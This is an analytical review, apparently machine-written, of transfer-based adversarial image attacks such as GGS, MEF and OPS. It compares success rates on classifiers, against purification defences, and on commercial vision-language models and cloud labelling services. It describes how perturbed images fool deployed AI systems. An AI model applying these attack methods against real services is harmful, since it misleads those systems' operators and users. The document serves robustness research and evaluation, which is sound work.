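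The result would require an unusual sequence of gradients. If all the gradients have the same length and consecutive gradients have a similarity of 0.10, the difference is the better estimate only when gradients two steps apart have a similarity above 0.23, more than twice that of consecutive gradients. This could happen if the gradients alternate between two directions, but not if they change direction gradually. If the difference was accidentally computed as newer minus older, the same positive similarity would mean that the samples move uphill.

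Their other evidence does not show whether NCS samples uphill or downhill. The losses at NCS's samples varied more than those at purely random samples, which they take as a sign that the inner search works. But moving some samples uphill and others downhill could also spread the losses. Success peaked at a shift of 2.4 levels and fell sharply at 3.2 levels and above. Neither direction explains such a low limit, since GGS shifts its samples 16 levels uphill on average and RAP searches up to 16 levels downhill.

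The final rules of NCS and MEF, as printed, do not match the theory. The theory calls for the least favourable point near each sample, but these rules follow a difference between old gradients that need not point downhill. The original rule approximates descent more directly but transferred less well. If the code behind the experiments uses different signs from the printed algorithms, the mismatch could be a misprint.

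NCS produces images with flat surroundings whatever the direction of its shift, but flatness is unlikely to explain its advantage over RAP. In the first version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNet-50. The average change in loss per unit of distance was 0.0634 for NCS and 0.0647 for RAP, and the standard deviations of the loss were 0.3937 and 0.3939. Although the surroundings were almost equally flat by both measures, NCS's images fooled the other models 94.0% of the time and RAP's 79.6%.

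### Why opposite directions can both help

One likely reason is that most of these attacks also average gradients over widely spread points, which improves transfer even without a shift. But the shifts seem to help too. GGS transfers better than random sampling at the same radius, and NCS succeeded more often as its shift increased from zero to 2.4 levels.

Both kinds of shift also show how the loss changes along the gradient, which random samples barely reveal. That would explain why EMI-FGSM can improve transfer with samples on both sides, and why the sign of the shift might matter less than the theories suggest.

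The best direction to sample may also change during an attack, as the benefit of RAP's late start suggests. Uphill samples may be more useful early on, when the attack still has to raise the loss, and downhill samples may be more useful once the image fools the surrogate.

Reversing the shift in GGS would help test these explanations, especially if the attack set the direction from a fresh gradient computed at each sample, since old gradients could make the direction less accurate. If only the uphill shift helped, something other than the search for weak neighbours would have to explain the gains of NCS and MEF.

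## How the methods compare on image classifiers and against defences

Niu and colleagues compared GGS with eight other attacks on nine classifiers, including ResNet-50, the surrogate used to generate all the adversarial images. Their reported averages include the surrogate, but the table below leaves it out because success on the surrogate is not transfer. The figures are success rates in percent.

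| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Two transformers | Three adversarially trained models | All eight | All eight, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 42.4 | 17.1 | 22.6 | 28.6 | under 0.1 |
| RAP | 69.3 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 46.1 | 0.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 59.6 | 39.5 | 42.3 | 48.1 | 0.5 |
| ANDA | 75.8 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 60.3 | 1.0 |
| GRA | 82.1 | 54.0 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 1.2 |
| PGN | 84.9 | 58.8 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 1.5 |
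| GGS | 90.6 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 79.9 | 8.5 |

GGS leads in every column. It beats PGN by about 12 points on the transformers, 6 on the convolutional networks and 3 on the adversarially trained models. Larger changes to the image do not explain the lead, since their average Euclidean size is 18.2 for GGS, 18.4 for PGN and 17.9 for GRA.

GGS also beats PGN when the images come from other surrogates, by 65.4% to 58.6% from Inception-v3 and by 81.3% to 72.3% from the transformer ViT-B. From Inception-v3, however, the lead is larger on convolutional networks (9.5 points) than on transformers (5.5), so guidance does not always help most when the target's architecture is very different from the surrogate's.

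Excluding the surrogate from the average matters most for targeted attacks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM has a higher printed average than GGS (10.6% versus 9.8%), but almost all of MI-FGSM's average comes from Inception-v3 itself. On the other eight models, GGS averages 1.5% and MI-FGSM less than 0.1%.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate model, GGS has an overall targeted success rate of 8.5%. This is more than five times PGN's rate but still low, and it varies from 28.6% on DenseNet-121 to 3.4% on ViT-B. All the attacks except RAP ran for only ten steps, which is few for a targeted attack.

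### Ten runs against NCS

Niu and colleagues also compared GGS with NCS, which shifts its random samples using gradients from earlier outer steps. They ran each attack ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results over six normally trained models, including the surrogate.

| Surrogate | GGS | NCS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| ViT-B | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.6% | 70.4% |

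With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average difference between NCS and GGS is about the size of the variation between runs, because larger differences on individual models cancel out. NCS does better on the two transformers, by about five and six points, and GGS does better on DenseNet-121 and Inception-ResNet-v2. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GGS's lead grows to about ten points (82.3% to 72.4%) when the surrogate is excluded from the average.

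Niu and colleagues' list of settings for the other attacks omits NCS, so it is unclear how well NCS was tuned. A second set of results gives some reason to doubt that it was tuned well.

### The benchmark of February 2026

Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks under the same settings, but did not include GGS. Their averages cover 13 models: the surrogate ResNet-50, seven other ordinary classifiers and five defences. MI-FGSM averages 38.3%, VMI-FGSM 52.7%, EMI-FGSM 54.7%, GRA 67.9% and PGN 70.6%. MEF, the successor to NCS, has the highest average of the gradient-based attacks, at 77.5%.

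These averages are not comparable with those of Niu and colleagues, who used different target models. But both groups tested adversarial images made on ResNet-50 against Inception-v3 and the transformers ViT and PiT, so the table gives average success on these three models. The gradient counts assume the usual ten outer steps and twenty samples, except that EMI-FGSM takes eleven samples and RAP takes 400 outer steps.

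| Attack | Gradients per image | Three shared targets, Niu and colleagues | Three shared targets, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | not tested | 44.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| GRA | 210 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| PGN | 400 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| RAP | 2,800 | 43.7% | 42.5% |
| GGS | 200 | 76.9% | not tested |
| MEF | 200 | not tested | 80.2% |

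The two groups' averages differ by less than 1.5 points for the five attacks in the table that both tested, so an indirect comparison between GGS and MEF is reasonable. MEF is 3.3 points ahead, mostly because it fools ViT 68.4% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GGS. The two are practically equal on PiT. This casts doubt on the claim that GGS is the strongest sampling method, though three targets and one surrogate are too few to establish that MEF is better.

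NCS averages 67.2% on the same three models in the ten-run test, 13 points below MEF, although the two attacks shift their samples by almost the same rule. One difference is that MEF scales every sampled gradient to the same size before averaging, so that no single sample dominates. Either refinements like this have a large effect, or Niu and colleagues did not get the best results NCS can give.

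### Weak baselines

Wang and colleagues found that many published attacks do worse than older ones. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in their results, ten have a lower average than VMI-FGSM. They blame comparisons that leave out strong earlier methods. A new attack can look like an advance if it is compared only with MI-FGSM and a few variants. Wang and colleagues found the same problem among attacks that transform the image, some of which had been compared only with gradient-based attacks.

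Part of this gap comes from a difference in computation, because VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per outer step and some of the attacks it beats compute only one. AI-FGTM, for example, computes one gradient per step and averages 36.3%. The fair comparison is with MI-FGSM, which also computes one per step but averages 38.3%, so the criticism still holds for AI-FGTM.

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within a category and reporting how much computation each attack needs. They also advise saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them, because many researchers test images whose pixel values are not whole numbers.

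Niu and colleagues chose stronger baselines than most, including GRA, PGN and ANDA. But their comparisons leave out MEF and EMI-FGSM.

### What survives at equal cost

The number of gradients a sampling attack computes is a good measure of its running time. In Niu and colleagues' timings, VMI-FGSM, GRA, PGN and GGS each compute roughly 1,000 gradients per second on ResNet-50. RAP takes about four seconds per image, twenty times as long as GGS.

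GGS keeps its advantage over most rivals when the number of gradients is taken into account. Random sampling uses the same 200 gradients but transfers less well, and GRA uses slightly more than 200. PGN uses twice as many as GGS, so matching the two would mean halving PGN's samples, which should widen GGS's lead.

GGS uses twenty times as many gradients as MI-FGSM, and much of its improvement over MI-FGSM comes from these extra gradients. Random sampling alone accounts for 35 of the 51 points between the two methods, and guidance for the other 16. MI-FGSM could use 200 gradients by taking 200 smaller steps, but this would probably not help much, since more steps tended to reduce transfer in the early experiments with I-FGSM.

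MEF needs the same amount of computation as GGS because it reuses old gradients to shift its samples. Qiu and colleagues report that it beats PGN by 4 points with half the computation and by 8 points with equal computation. Reuse may even improve the attack. On 100 adversarial images made on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3, MEF with reused gradients succeeded 90% to 98% of the time within ten outer steps. When Qiu and colleagues computed one to four new gradients to move each sample toward lower loss, the success rate was 84% to 90% after 100 steps. They argue that a precise search for low-loss neighbours is too strong for the outer steps to counter, because each outer step has to raise the loss at all those neighbours with a single change to the image.

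### Random transformations as sampling

An attacker can also sample by transforming the image instead of adding noise to it. The earliest attack of this kind in the benchmark, DIM, resizes the image at random, pads it back to a fixed size and computes the gradient there. Resizing and padding are linear operations, so they amount to multiplying the image by a matrix A. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original pixels is

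$$\nabla_x L(Ax, y) = A^{\top} \nabla L(Ax, y)$$

where $A^{\top}$ carries each gradient value back to the pixels that produced it. Averaging over random choices of A then raises the average loss over transformed copies, just as averaging over noise raises the average loss over noisy copies.

The transformed copies can differ from the original image much more than the copies with added noise do. Suppose part of a photograph has fine stripes that alternate between pixel values of 80 and 180. Shifting the image sideways by one stripe changes every value in that part by 100 levels, yet the picture looks the same. Noise with a radius of 32 levels can't change any value that much, and noise strong enough to do so would hide the stripes.

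Wang and colleagues tested 19 attacks of this kind, nearly all built on MI-FGSM. SIM, which averages over copies of the image at reduced pixel intensity, scored 47.9%. Admix, which mixes in a little of an image from another class, scored 56.6%. BSR, which cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, scored 74.0%.

DIM averages 49.6% with a single gradient per outer step, only three points below VMI-FGSM, and uses a twentieth of the computation. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, found DIM well ahead when they made adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tried them on eight other models. DIM, which randomly resizes the image, averaged 82.9%, and VMI-FGSM averaged 74.5%. All their success rates are much higher than in the benchmark, including 63.7% for MI-FGSM, and it is unclear why. The ranking of DIM and VMI-FGSM therefore depends on details of the set-up, but in both cases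 one random resize per step improves success rates with very little extra computation.

### Sampling transformations and noise together

The highest score in the benchmark by far, 91.2%, belongs to OPS. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, designed it to combine random transformations with random noise. It looks for the image with the highest average loss over both:

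$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta,\, \text{op}}\left[L(\text{op}(x' + \delta),\, y)\right]$$

Each outer step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Draw $N_e$ noise patterns from neighbourhoods of several different radii.
3. For each noise pattern, draw $N_p$ transformations, and compute the gradient at every noisy, transformed copy.
4. Average all the gradients, add the result to the momentum and take a signed step.

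OPS starts with a basic set of transformations that includes ordinary data augmentation, changes of pixel intensity, and resizing with padding. It also chains several of these transformations. It samples equally from chains of each chosen length so that both mild and strong distortions appear.

Guo and colleagues think of this as sampling models instead of images. Adding noise $\delta$ to the surrogate's input is equivalent to using a slightly different model, $f'(x) = f(x + \delta)$, whose loss surface is a shifted copy of the original. The earlier example with three hills relies on this assumption. Image transformations add models that differ from the surrogate in other ways, such as one that shrinks every image before classifying it.

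Their argument that these models resemble real targets is weak. They define the distance between two models as the difference between their average losses on natural images. Accurate models all have a low average loss, so they are close by this measure. Two models with the same average loss have a distance of zero even if they misclassify entirely different photographs. The theory gives a reason to use transformations that leave images recognisable to the surrogate, but no reason to expect these transformations to make it imitate any particular target.

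### The cost of OPS

With T outer steps, OPS computes

$$T \cdot (N_p \cdot N_e + 1)$$

gradients. Four noise patterns and four transformations give 170 over ten steps, slightly fewer than GGS. Ten of each give 1,010, and thirty of each, the largest setting that Guo and colleagues tried, give 9,010.

Guo and colleagues plotted success rate against running time for images made on ResNet-18 and tested on ViT, and concluded that OPS beats earlier attacks on both measures. They labelled five results, apparently those for the five settings that need the most computation. The success rate rises only from 71.2% to 76.3% across these settings as the number of gradients increases ninefold, so most of the extra computation adds little. The plot includes PGN, GRA and NCS, but not GGS or MEF.

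Wang and colleagues give each attack's settings only in their published code, so readers cannot tell from the paper how many gradients the attack used to score 91.2%. Its 14-point lead over MEF is large, but the two attacks may not have used the same number of gradients.

### Variety or guidance

The results of Niu and colleagues allow a partial comparison of the two ways of improving an attack. The table shows the average success of images made on ResNet-50 against the eight other models.

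| Where the gradients come from | Image not transformed | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 28.6% | 45.5% |
| Random sampling | 63.7% | not tested |
| GGS | 79.9% | 89.1% |

Guidance cuts the share of images that fail to transfer from 36% to 20%, and adding random resizing cuts it to 11% without requiring more gradients. Each change removes slightly under half of the remaining failures, so guidance and variety look complementary and about equally useful here.

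We need the missing result, for random sampling with resizing, to judge how much guidance adds once the samples are varied enough. Guidance would add very little if that result were, say, 87%, but as much as before if it were 75%.

Combining GGS with intensity scaling (88.9%) or Admix (89.5%) gives almost the same result as combining it with resizing. Both combinations probably need more computation, because the original methods compute gradients on several copies of each sample. With the surrogate included, the average for Admix should be 90.6%, as the printed figure of 85.5% does not match the results for the individual models.

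Combining GGS with another method sometimes works less well than using GGS alone. SSM, which adds noise to the image and randomly rescales its frequency components, rises from 71.3% to 78.5% when combined with GGS. Niu and colleagues count this as an improvement, but GGS alone reaches 79.9%. GRA combined with GGS also falls short of that, at 76.1%. SSM and GRA already spread their samples widely, so adding the guided shift may push many of them too far. On ViT-B, both combinations do worse than either method alone.

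OPS gets its variety from purely random choices, and it averages 94.9% on Inception-v3, ViT and PiT, compared with 85.9% for GGS with resizing. A more direct comparison is with L2T, the attack from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), which learns which transformations to sample. L2T gives each operation a probability, draws several sequences of operations, updates the image, and then adjusts the probabilities. It averages 76.4% in the benchmark, far below OPS.

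Targeted attacks reverse this result. In the 300-step tests of Wang and colleagues, L2T made seven ordinary target models give the chosen label 77.6% of the time on average, and OPS only 23.7%. On the surrogate, L2T succeeded 100% of the time and OPS 84.4%. GRA and PGN have similar trouble with targeted attacks. Averaging over very different copies may make it hard to raise the probability of any one class on all of them. An untargeted attack only has to cause a wrong answer on most copies, and the wrong answers can differ.

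Variety seems to matter at least as much as guidance for untargeted attacks, while the choice of samples matters more for targeted attacks. Both conclusions are based on comparisons between methods that may have used different numbers of gradients.

### Newer attacks

Research since the benchmark has gone in several directions but has not tested GGS. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) keeps OPS's sampling but changes the outer step. The step for each pixel value is smaller when that value's accumulated gradient falls below its earlier peak, whereas a signed step always has the same size.

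Mi, Zhong and Li (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation*, sample in a new way. Their attack, LPAA, takes the change δ that it has made to the image so far, erases a random part of it, and enlarges the rest by a factor β. With M for a random pattern of zeros and ones, each sample is

$$x + \beta \cdot M \odot \delta = x_t + (\beta M - 1) \odot \delta$$

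where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. If a value has moved from 120 to 130 and β is 2, a sample has it at either 120 or 140. LPAA therefore samples backwards along its own path at some pixels and further forwards at others.

With ResNet-50 as the source model, LPAA averages 78.5% success on ten other models, compared with 75.0% for PGN. Momentum-guided sampling also relies on accumulated information, but it did worse than random sampling in Niu and colleagues' tests. LPAA may do better because its random pattern changes with every sample, which keeps the samples from clustering in one part of the neighbourhood. Mi and colleagues did not compare LPAA with GGS, MEF or OPS, so its rank among the strongest attacks is unknown.

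Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, adjust the surrogate's weights during the attack and learn a better starting point for the image. They report large gains from adding this to existing attacks. Their baselines include VMI-FGSM and RAP but not PGN, MEF or GGS.

*Season* has the same limitation. It separates each gradient into coarse and fine patterns and handles them differently. This adds 15.5 points to a weak attack that averages 53.5%, but only one point to random resizing, which averages 82.9%. Gains over old baselines are therefore a poor guide to how much a method improves on current ones.

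The evidence for GGS comes almost entirely from the researchers who proposed it. Their figures for other attacks closely match those in the benchmark, which makes their results more credible but does not confirm the figures for GGS itself.

### Success against defences

Niu and colleagues also tested images from ResNet-50 on all nine models behind seven defences. Each defence processes the image before it reaches the classifier, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing the number of colour levels, or removing suspected noise with a neural network. GGS has the highest average, 71.1%, followed by PGN with 69.3%.

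GGS's lead over PGN comes from the simpler defences. It leads by about five points each against random resizing and colour reduction, and by three against JPEG compression. It trails by less than a point against NRP, a neural network trained to remove adversarial changes, and by about five points (42.1% to 47.0%) against DiffPure, a diffusion purification defence. DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise along with much of the attack.

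The result raises the possibility that GGS gains its higher loss at the price of fragility. An attack that climbs closer to a peak might depend on fine details that purification destroys. A comparison with other attacks points to a different cause:

| Attack | Sampling radius | Success without a defence | Success under DiffPure | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 36.5% | 19.2% | 53% |
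| VMI-FGSM | 24 levels | 53.8% | 28.0% | 52% |
| GGS | 32 levels | 82.1% | 42.1% | 51% |
| PGN | 48 levels | 76.5% | 47.0% | 61% |
| GRA | 56 levels | 73.4% | 46.2% | 63% |

After purification, GGS keeps about the same share of its success as MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM. PGN and GRA, which sample most widely, are the exceptions. The shares are approximate because both success rates include photographs that the models would misclassify without any attack, and purification probably adds to those errors.

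MEF, which samples within 32 levels as GGS does, fits the same pattern. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it beats PGN 86.7% to 75.7% on the seven ordinary target models, but under DiffPure the two are about equal, at 44.3% and 44.5%. MEF's advantage also disappears on an adversarially trained model and on one protected by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

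Even I-FGSM, which barely transfers, has a 39.7% success rate against the adversarially trained model in the benchmark, and PGN reaches only 49.0%. Most of these errors are probably mistakes the model would make without an attack, since adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered photographs. Attacks can therefore differ only within a narrow range.

### Coarse patterns and fine ones

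Wide sampling may help against purification by making the change to the image coarser. Niu and colleagues measured how much each attack alters the image's low-frequency component, which contains its broad shapes and shading. GRA changes the image less than GGS overall (17.9 against 18.2) but alters the low-frequency component more (12.9 against 12.5). PGN alters that component most, at 13.2. A defence that adds and removes fine noise should leave more of a coarse change intact.

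TIM, an older method, provides stronger evidence. It blurs the gradient to approximate averaging gradients over shifted copies of the image. In the benchmark, adding TIM to MI-FGSM lowers average success on the seven ordinary target models from 34.3% to 31.1%, but raises success under DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%. Blurring the gradient makes the change to the image coarser without searching for flatter surroundings, so coarseness alone can make an attack much more resistant to purification.

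Blurring the gradient with TIM also improves GGS against adversarially trained models, where it is weakest. In the combination tests of Niu and colleagues, GGS with TIM fooled the three adversarially trained models 82.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% for GGS alone. Average success on the convolutional networks and the transformers rose by about a percentage point. On the surrogate, targeted success fell only from 90.7% to 89.7%. Blurring should have reduced it much more if a high loss required fragile details.

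OPS is further evidence that an attack can be both strong and robust. It succeeds in 96.5% of attempts against the seven ordinary target models and 88.9% under DiffPure, where no other transformation-based attack exceeds 46.5%. Its samples include resized and noisy copies of the image, so the perturbation has to remain effective after some of the same processing that a defence applies.

Niu and colleagues did not test GGS against purification with either blurred gradients or a wider sampling radius. Both tests would be simple. If either change made GGS perform as well as PGN against DiffPure while keeping its targeted success on the surrogate high, its weakness against purification would come from the kind of noise it samples rather than the height of the loss it reaches.

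## Classifier-made perturbations tested on vision-language models

The targets so far have all been image classifiers. Vision-language models mostly learn from captioned pictures, so an image made to fool ImageNet classifiers may not affect them. Niu and colleagues tested this with images made using three classifiers at once.

### Three surrogates instead of one

The three surrogates were ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and the transformer ViT-B. In Niu and colleagues' classifier tests, using all three improved untargeted transfer for every method. On the six test models that were not surrogates, MI-FGSM's average success rose from 28.8% with ResNet-50 alone to 52.9% with all three, PGN's from 75.9% to 87.4%, and GGS's from 81.6% to 94.2%. GGS reached 96.0% when the surrogates were included in the average.

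The targeted results were less even. GGS's average on the same six models rose from 9.6% to 16.2%, while no other method exceeded 3.3%. Its success rate rose from 8.6% to 24.9% on InceptionResNet-v2 but fell from 28.6% to 23.8% on DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 is the target most similar to ResNet-50, and optimizing an image against two other surrogates as well probably makes it transfer less effectively to models like ResNet-50.

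### Five commercial models

Niu and colleagues showed the images made with three surrogate models to five 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model received an image with its true label and had to decide whether the main content matched the label, so the correct answer was always yes. On average, the models answered correctly for 79.2% of the clean images and 47.5% of those altered with GGS.

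| Model | Clean | MI-FGSM | PGN | GGS | Share of correct answers lost under GGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 77.0% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 77.3% | 49.0% | 37.8% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.6% | 81.8% | 69.6% | 61.1% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.9% | 76.5% | 64.1% | 55.7% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 61.0% | 45.1% | 40.0% | 41% |

GGS was the most effective attack on every model, and PGN came second. GGS's lead over PGN ranged from 5 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13 on GPT-4o. If each figure comes from the usual 1,000 photographs, chance is unlikely to explain such consistent differences. MI-FGSM had almost no effect on GPT-4o, although its images fooled about half of the non-surrogate classifiers.

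### The same order, a smaller effect

The next table compares the two experiments. GI-FGSM is a momentum attack that takes a few preliminary steps to initialise its running total. The last column gives the fall in correct answers as a share of the 79.2% that were correct on clean pictures.

| Attack | Success on six other classifiers | Correct answers, five vision-language models | Share of correct answers lost |
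|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 52.9% | 74.7% | 6% |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4% | 74.2% | 6% |
| GI-FGSM | 66.0% | 72.1% | 9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.8% | 70.0% | 12% |
| RAP | 74.2% | 65.5% | 17% |
| ANDA | 85.5% | 62.3% | 21% |
| GRA | 87.2% | 58.5% | 26% |
| PGN | 87.4% | 56.8% | 28% |
| GGS | 94.2% | 47.5% | 40% |

The nine methods rank in the same order in both experiments. If the classifier average includes the three surrogates, GRA and PGN swap places and the rank correlation is 0.98. The order is less stable on individual models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, MI-FGSM did slightly more damage than VMI-FGSM. But GGS, PGN and GRA ranked first, second and third on all five models.

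The vision-language models are much harder to fool than the classifiers, and by a similar factor for every method when success is measured in odds (successes per failure). GGS has about 16 successes per failure on the six classifiers. On the vision-language models, it spoils about two correct answers for every three it leaves correct, so its odds are about 25 times lower. The factor is 19 for MI-FGSM and ranges from 14 to 25 across all nine methods. The comparison is approximate because the classifier rates include errors on clean pictures.

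A roughly constant factor suggests that vision-language models are harder targets of the same kind, and that no method's rank depends on something specific to classifiers. It also means that a small difference near the top of the classifier scale can understate a large one. GGS beats PGN by 7 points on the six classifiers, where both are close to the maximum, and by 9 points on the vision-language models, where neither is.

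The results do not show how much of GGS's lead comes from guiding its samples, because Niu and colleagues did not test the vision-language models on images made with plain random sampling. In the classifier experiments, comparing GGS with plain random sampling isolated the effect of guidance.

### Wrong answers without an attack

The five models rejected the true label for 20.8% of the clean pictures, and GGS raised this to 52.5%, its attack success rate. Its effect is better described as a net loss of 40% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers lost could be higher, because the attack may also turn some wrong answers into right ones. Only results for individual pictures would show how often this happens.

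Some failures on clean images probably come from the instructions. Niu and colleagues told each model to act as a strict classification expert and to answer yes only if the picture matched the label completely. ImageNet's labels are often narrow, such as a single breed of dog, so a model following these instructions might reject a label that a person would accept.

The yes-or-no form makes the scores harder to interpret. Each question gives the right label, so a model that always answers "yes" would get every picture right, and the label may help a model see past the perturbation. A grainy picture, however, could make a strict model more cautious, so that it answers "no" while still recognising the object. Pairing the same pictures with false labels would separate these effects. If a model answered "no" more often for the altered pictures whatever the label, the drop in its score would partly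 reflect caution. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10, which could have revealed smaller effects, but Niu and colleagues report only the yes-or-no answers.

The results of such a question can depend heavily on the model. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) describes attacks that alter both a picture and its caption, using a surrogate model that matches images with text. A vision-language model is then asked whether the two match. The four attacks tested succeeded 90% to 94% of the time on LLaVA-Mistral-7B, an openly available model, and 51% to 71% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The narrow range on LLaVA-Mistral-7B may mean that it often answers no, whatever the perturbation.

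### Damage from noise

Niu and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size, so general damage to the image could explain some of the drop. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise this objection against the whole literature in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, arguing that untargeted success at a budget of 16/255 may reflect distortion rather than a weakness that models share.

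The tests covered several attacks on 500 images that every model classified correctly before the attack. Images that MEF made on ResNet-50 fooled three other classifiers 49.4% of the time with a perturbation budget of 16/255, but only 8.6% of the time at 4/255. When the attack aimed at a chosen class at 16/255, the rate was 1.6%.

These falls do not show that distortion explains the original rate, because a smaller budget also weakens a perturbation that exploits a real shared weakness, and targeted attacks are harder for other reasons. In the same tests, a plain iterative attack with the full budget of 16/255 fooled the other classifiers only 6.2% of the time, so a change of that size is not enough by itself.

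MI-FGSM provides a similar check on the vision-language models. With the same budget as GGS, it lowered their accuracy by only 4.5 points, compared with 31.6 for GGS. The check is imperfect because MI-FGSM's changes may be smaller in total or finer in texture. ANDA's perturbations are closer in size to GGS's, which were only about 5% larger by Euclidean length when both attacks used ResNet-50. With three surrogates, the models answered correctly for 62.3% of ANDA's pictures and 47.5% of GGS's. The difference in size is unlikely to explain that gap, although a difference in spatial pattern might.

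### Cloud labelling services

Niu and colleagues also tested the nine methods on the general image-labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. They do not say which surrogates they used. On average, the services labelled 60.3% of the clean pictures correctly, with a range from 47.0% for Tencent to 81.3% for Alibaba. Accuracy fell to 31.1% with MI-FGSM, 22.0% with PGN and 15.6% with GGS.

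GGS removed 74% of the labelling services' correct labels, almost twice the share of correct answers it removed from the vision-language models. MI-FGSM removed 48% of the services' correct labels and 6% of the vision-language models' correct answers. The labelling services therefore resemble ordinary classifiers more closely than the vision-language models do, though the comparison is uncertain because the services and the models were scored differently.

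The methods again rank in much the same order as on the six classifiers. The main exception is MI-FGSM, which ranks sixth instead of last because it reduced Huawei's accuracy to 25.0%, while the closely related NI-FGSM and GI-FGSM left it near 50%. That figure may be an error or the result of an unusual run. On the other three services, the only difference from the classifier order is that NI-FGSM and GI-FGSM swap places.

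Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, show how much the scoring rule matters. They tested images made on ResNet-50 against the services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. MI-FGSM succeeded 55.4% of the time when only the service's first label had to be wrong, but 26.7% when all of the first five did. So in many of the successes under the first rule, the correct label was still among the first five, ranked below another label.

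### Newer models and open-ended answers

A revised version of the same paper includes tests on twelve vision-language models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Liu and Wang used four attacks: MI-FGSM; ILA, which disturbs the surrogate's intermediate features; BPA, which changes how gradients pass back through the surrogate's layers; and the block-shuffling attack BSR. They did not test GGS or PGN on these models.

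They ran each attack with and without their own addition, LI-Boost, which is another form of gradient sampling. Before each outer step, LI-Boost shifts the perturbation by up to six pixels in each direction while the photograph stays in place, and averages the gradients from thirty such shifts.

Liu and Wang had the models name the main object in one word instead of answering yes or no. In a separate test on the six commercial models, they asked for a caption. GPT-4o rated how closely the captions of the clean and altered pictures matched, from 1 to 10, and a score below 8 counted as a successful attack. The instructions reserved scores below 8 for captions with a wrong object or action, or worse. All the altered pictures were made using ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

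| Attack | Eight other classifiers | One-word naming, twelve vision-language models | Captioning, six commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILA | 25.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 28.2% | 30.3% | 30.8% |
| ILA with LI-Boost | 38.3% | 36.7% | 39.6% |
| MI-FGSM with LI-Boost | 41.6% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| BPA | 67.2% | 51.2% | 60.3% |
| BPA with LI-Boost | 74.5% | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| BSR | 81.9% | 58.6% | 66.4% |
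| BSR with LI-Boost | 90.0% | 66.5% | 76.0% |

The attacks rank in a similar order here too, even though this test used different attacks, newer models and a question without the label. The rank correlation with the classifier results is 0.98 for naming and 0.95 for captioning. LI-Boost improved naming attacks by 5 to 9 points, so this kind of sampling also helps against vision-language models. LI-Boost uses about thirty times as many gradients, but the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. When Liu and Wang ran MI-FGSM for 300 steps to match that computation, its success on Inception-v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%.

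In the table, MI-FGSM does slightly better on the vision-language models than on the classifiers, but this is probably an artefact rather than a sign that weak attacks keep their full strength. Liu and Wang report no error rate for clean pictures, and a model asked for one word may choose a name that does not match the reference even without an attack. Captions can also vary for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

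Differences between attacks are less sensitive to such errors. Replacing ILA with BSR raises success by 56.5 points on the eight classifiers but by only 30.5 points in the naming test. The effect shrinks, as Niu and colleagues found, though by less than in their experiment. The choice of classifiers also matters. BSR succeeded only 53.1% of the time on the transformer ViT, the hardest of the eight to fool. Part of the apparent resistance of vision-language models may therefore be the familiar difficulty of transferring attacks from a convolutional network to a transformer.

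Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. In the naming test, BSR succeeded 62.2% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 54.4% on GPT-4o. However, the weakest attack, ILA, also did better on GPT-5.2, and BSR beat it by 34 points on both models, so the two models may differ in how they name objects rather than in how easily the attack misleads them. BSR did worse on Qwen3-VL than on its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, but its lead over ILA was again similar on both, at about 30 points.

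*On Success and Simplicity* reports different results for an attack that alters both the image and the caption. The attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% and 47% of the time on two small GPT-5 models. This does not contradict Liu and Wang's results, because the study used a different kind of surrogate, but it is a reason not to apply success rates from one generation of models to the next.

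Liu and Wang also measured flatness on the surrogate, using the average change in loss within 32/255. LI-Boost slightly increased flatness for every attack it improved. However, flatness did not predict success across attacks. The average change was 0.51 for MI-FGSM and 2.75 for BSR, but BSR succeeded about twice as often on the vision-language models. Liu and Wang point out that BSR reaches higher losses, which leave more room for the loss to change.

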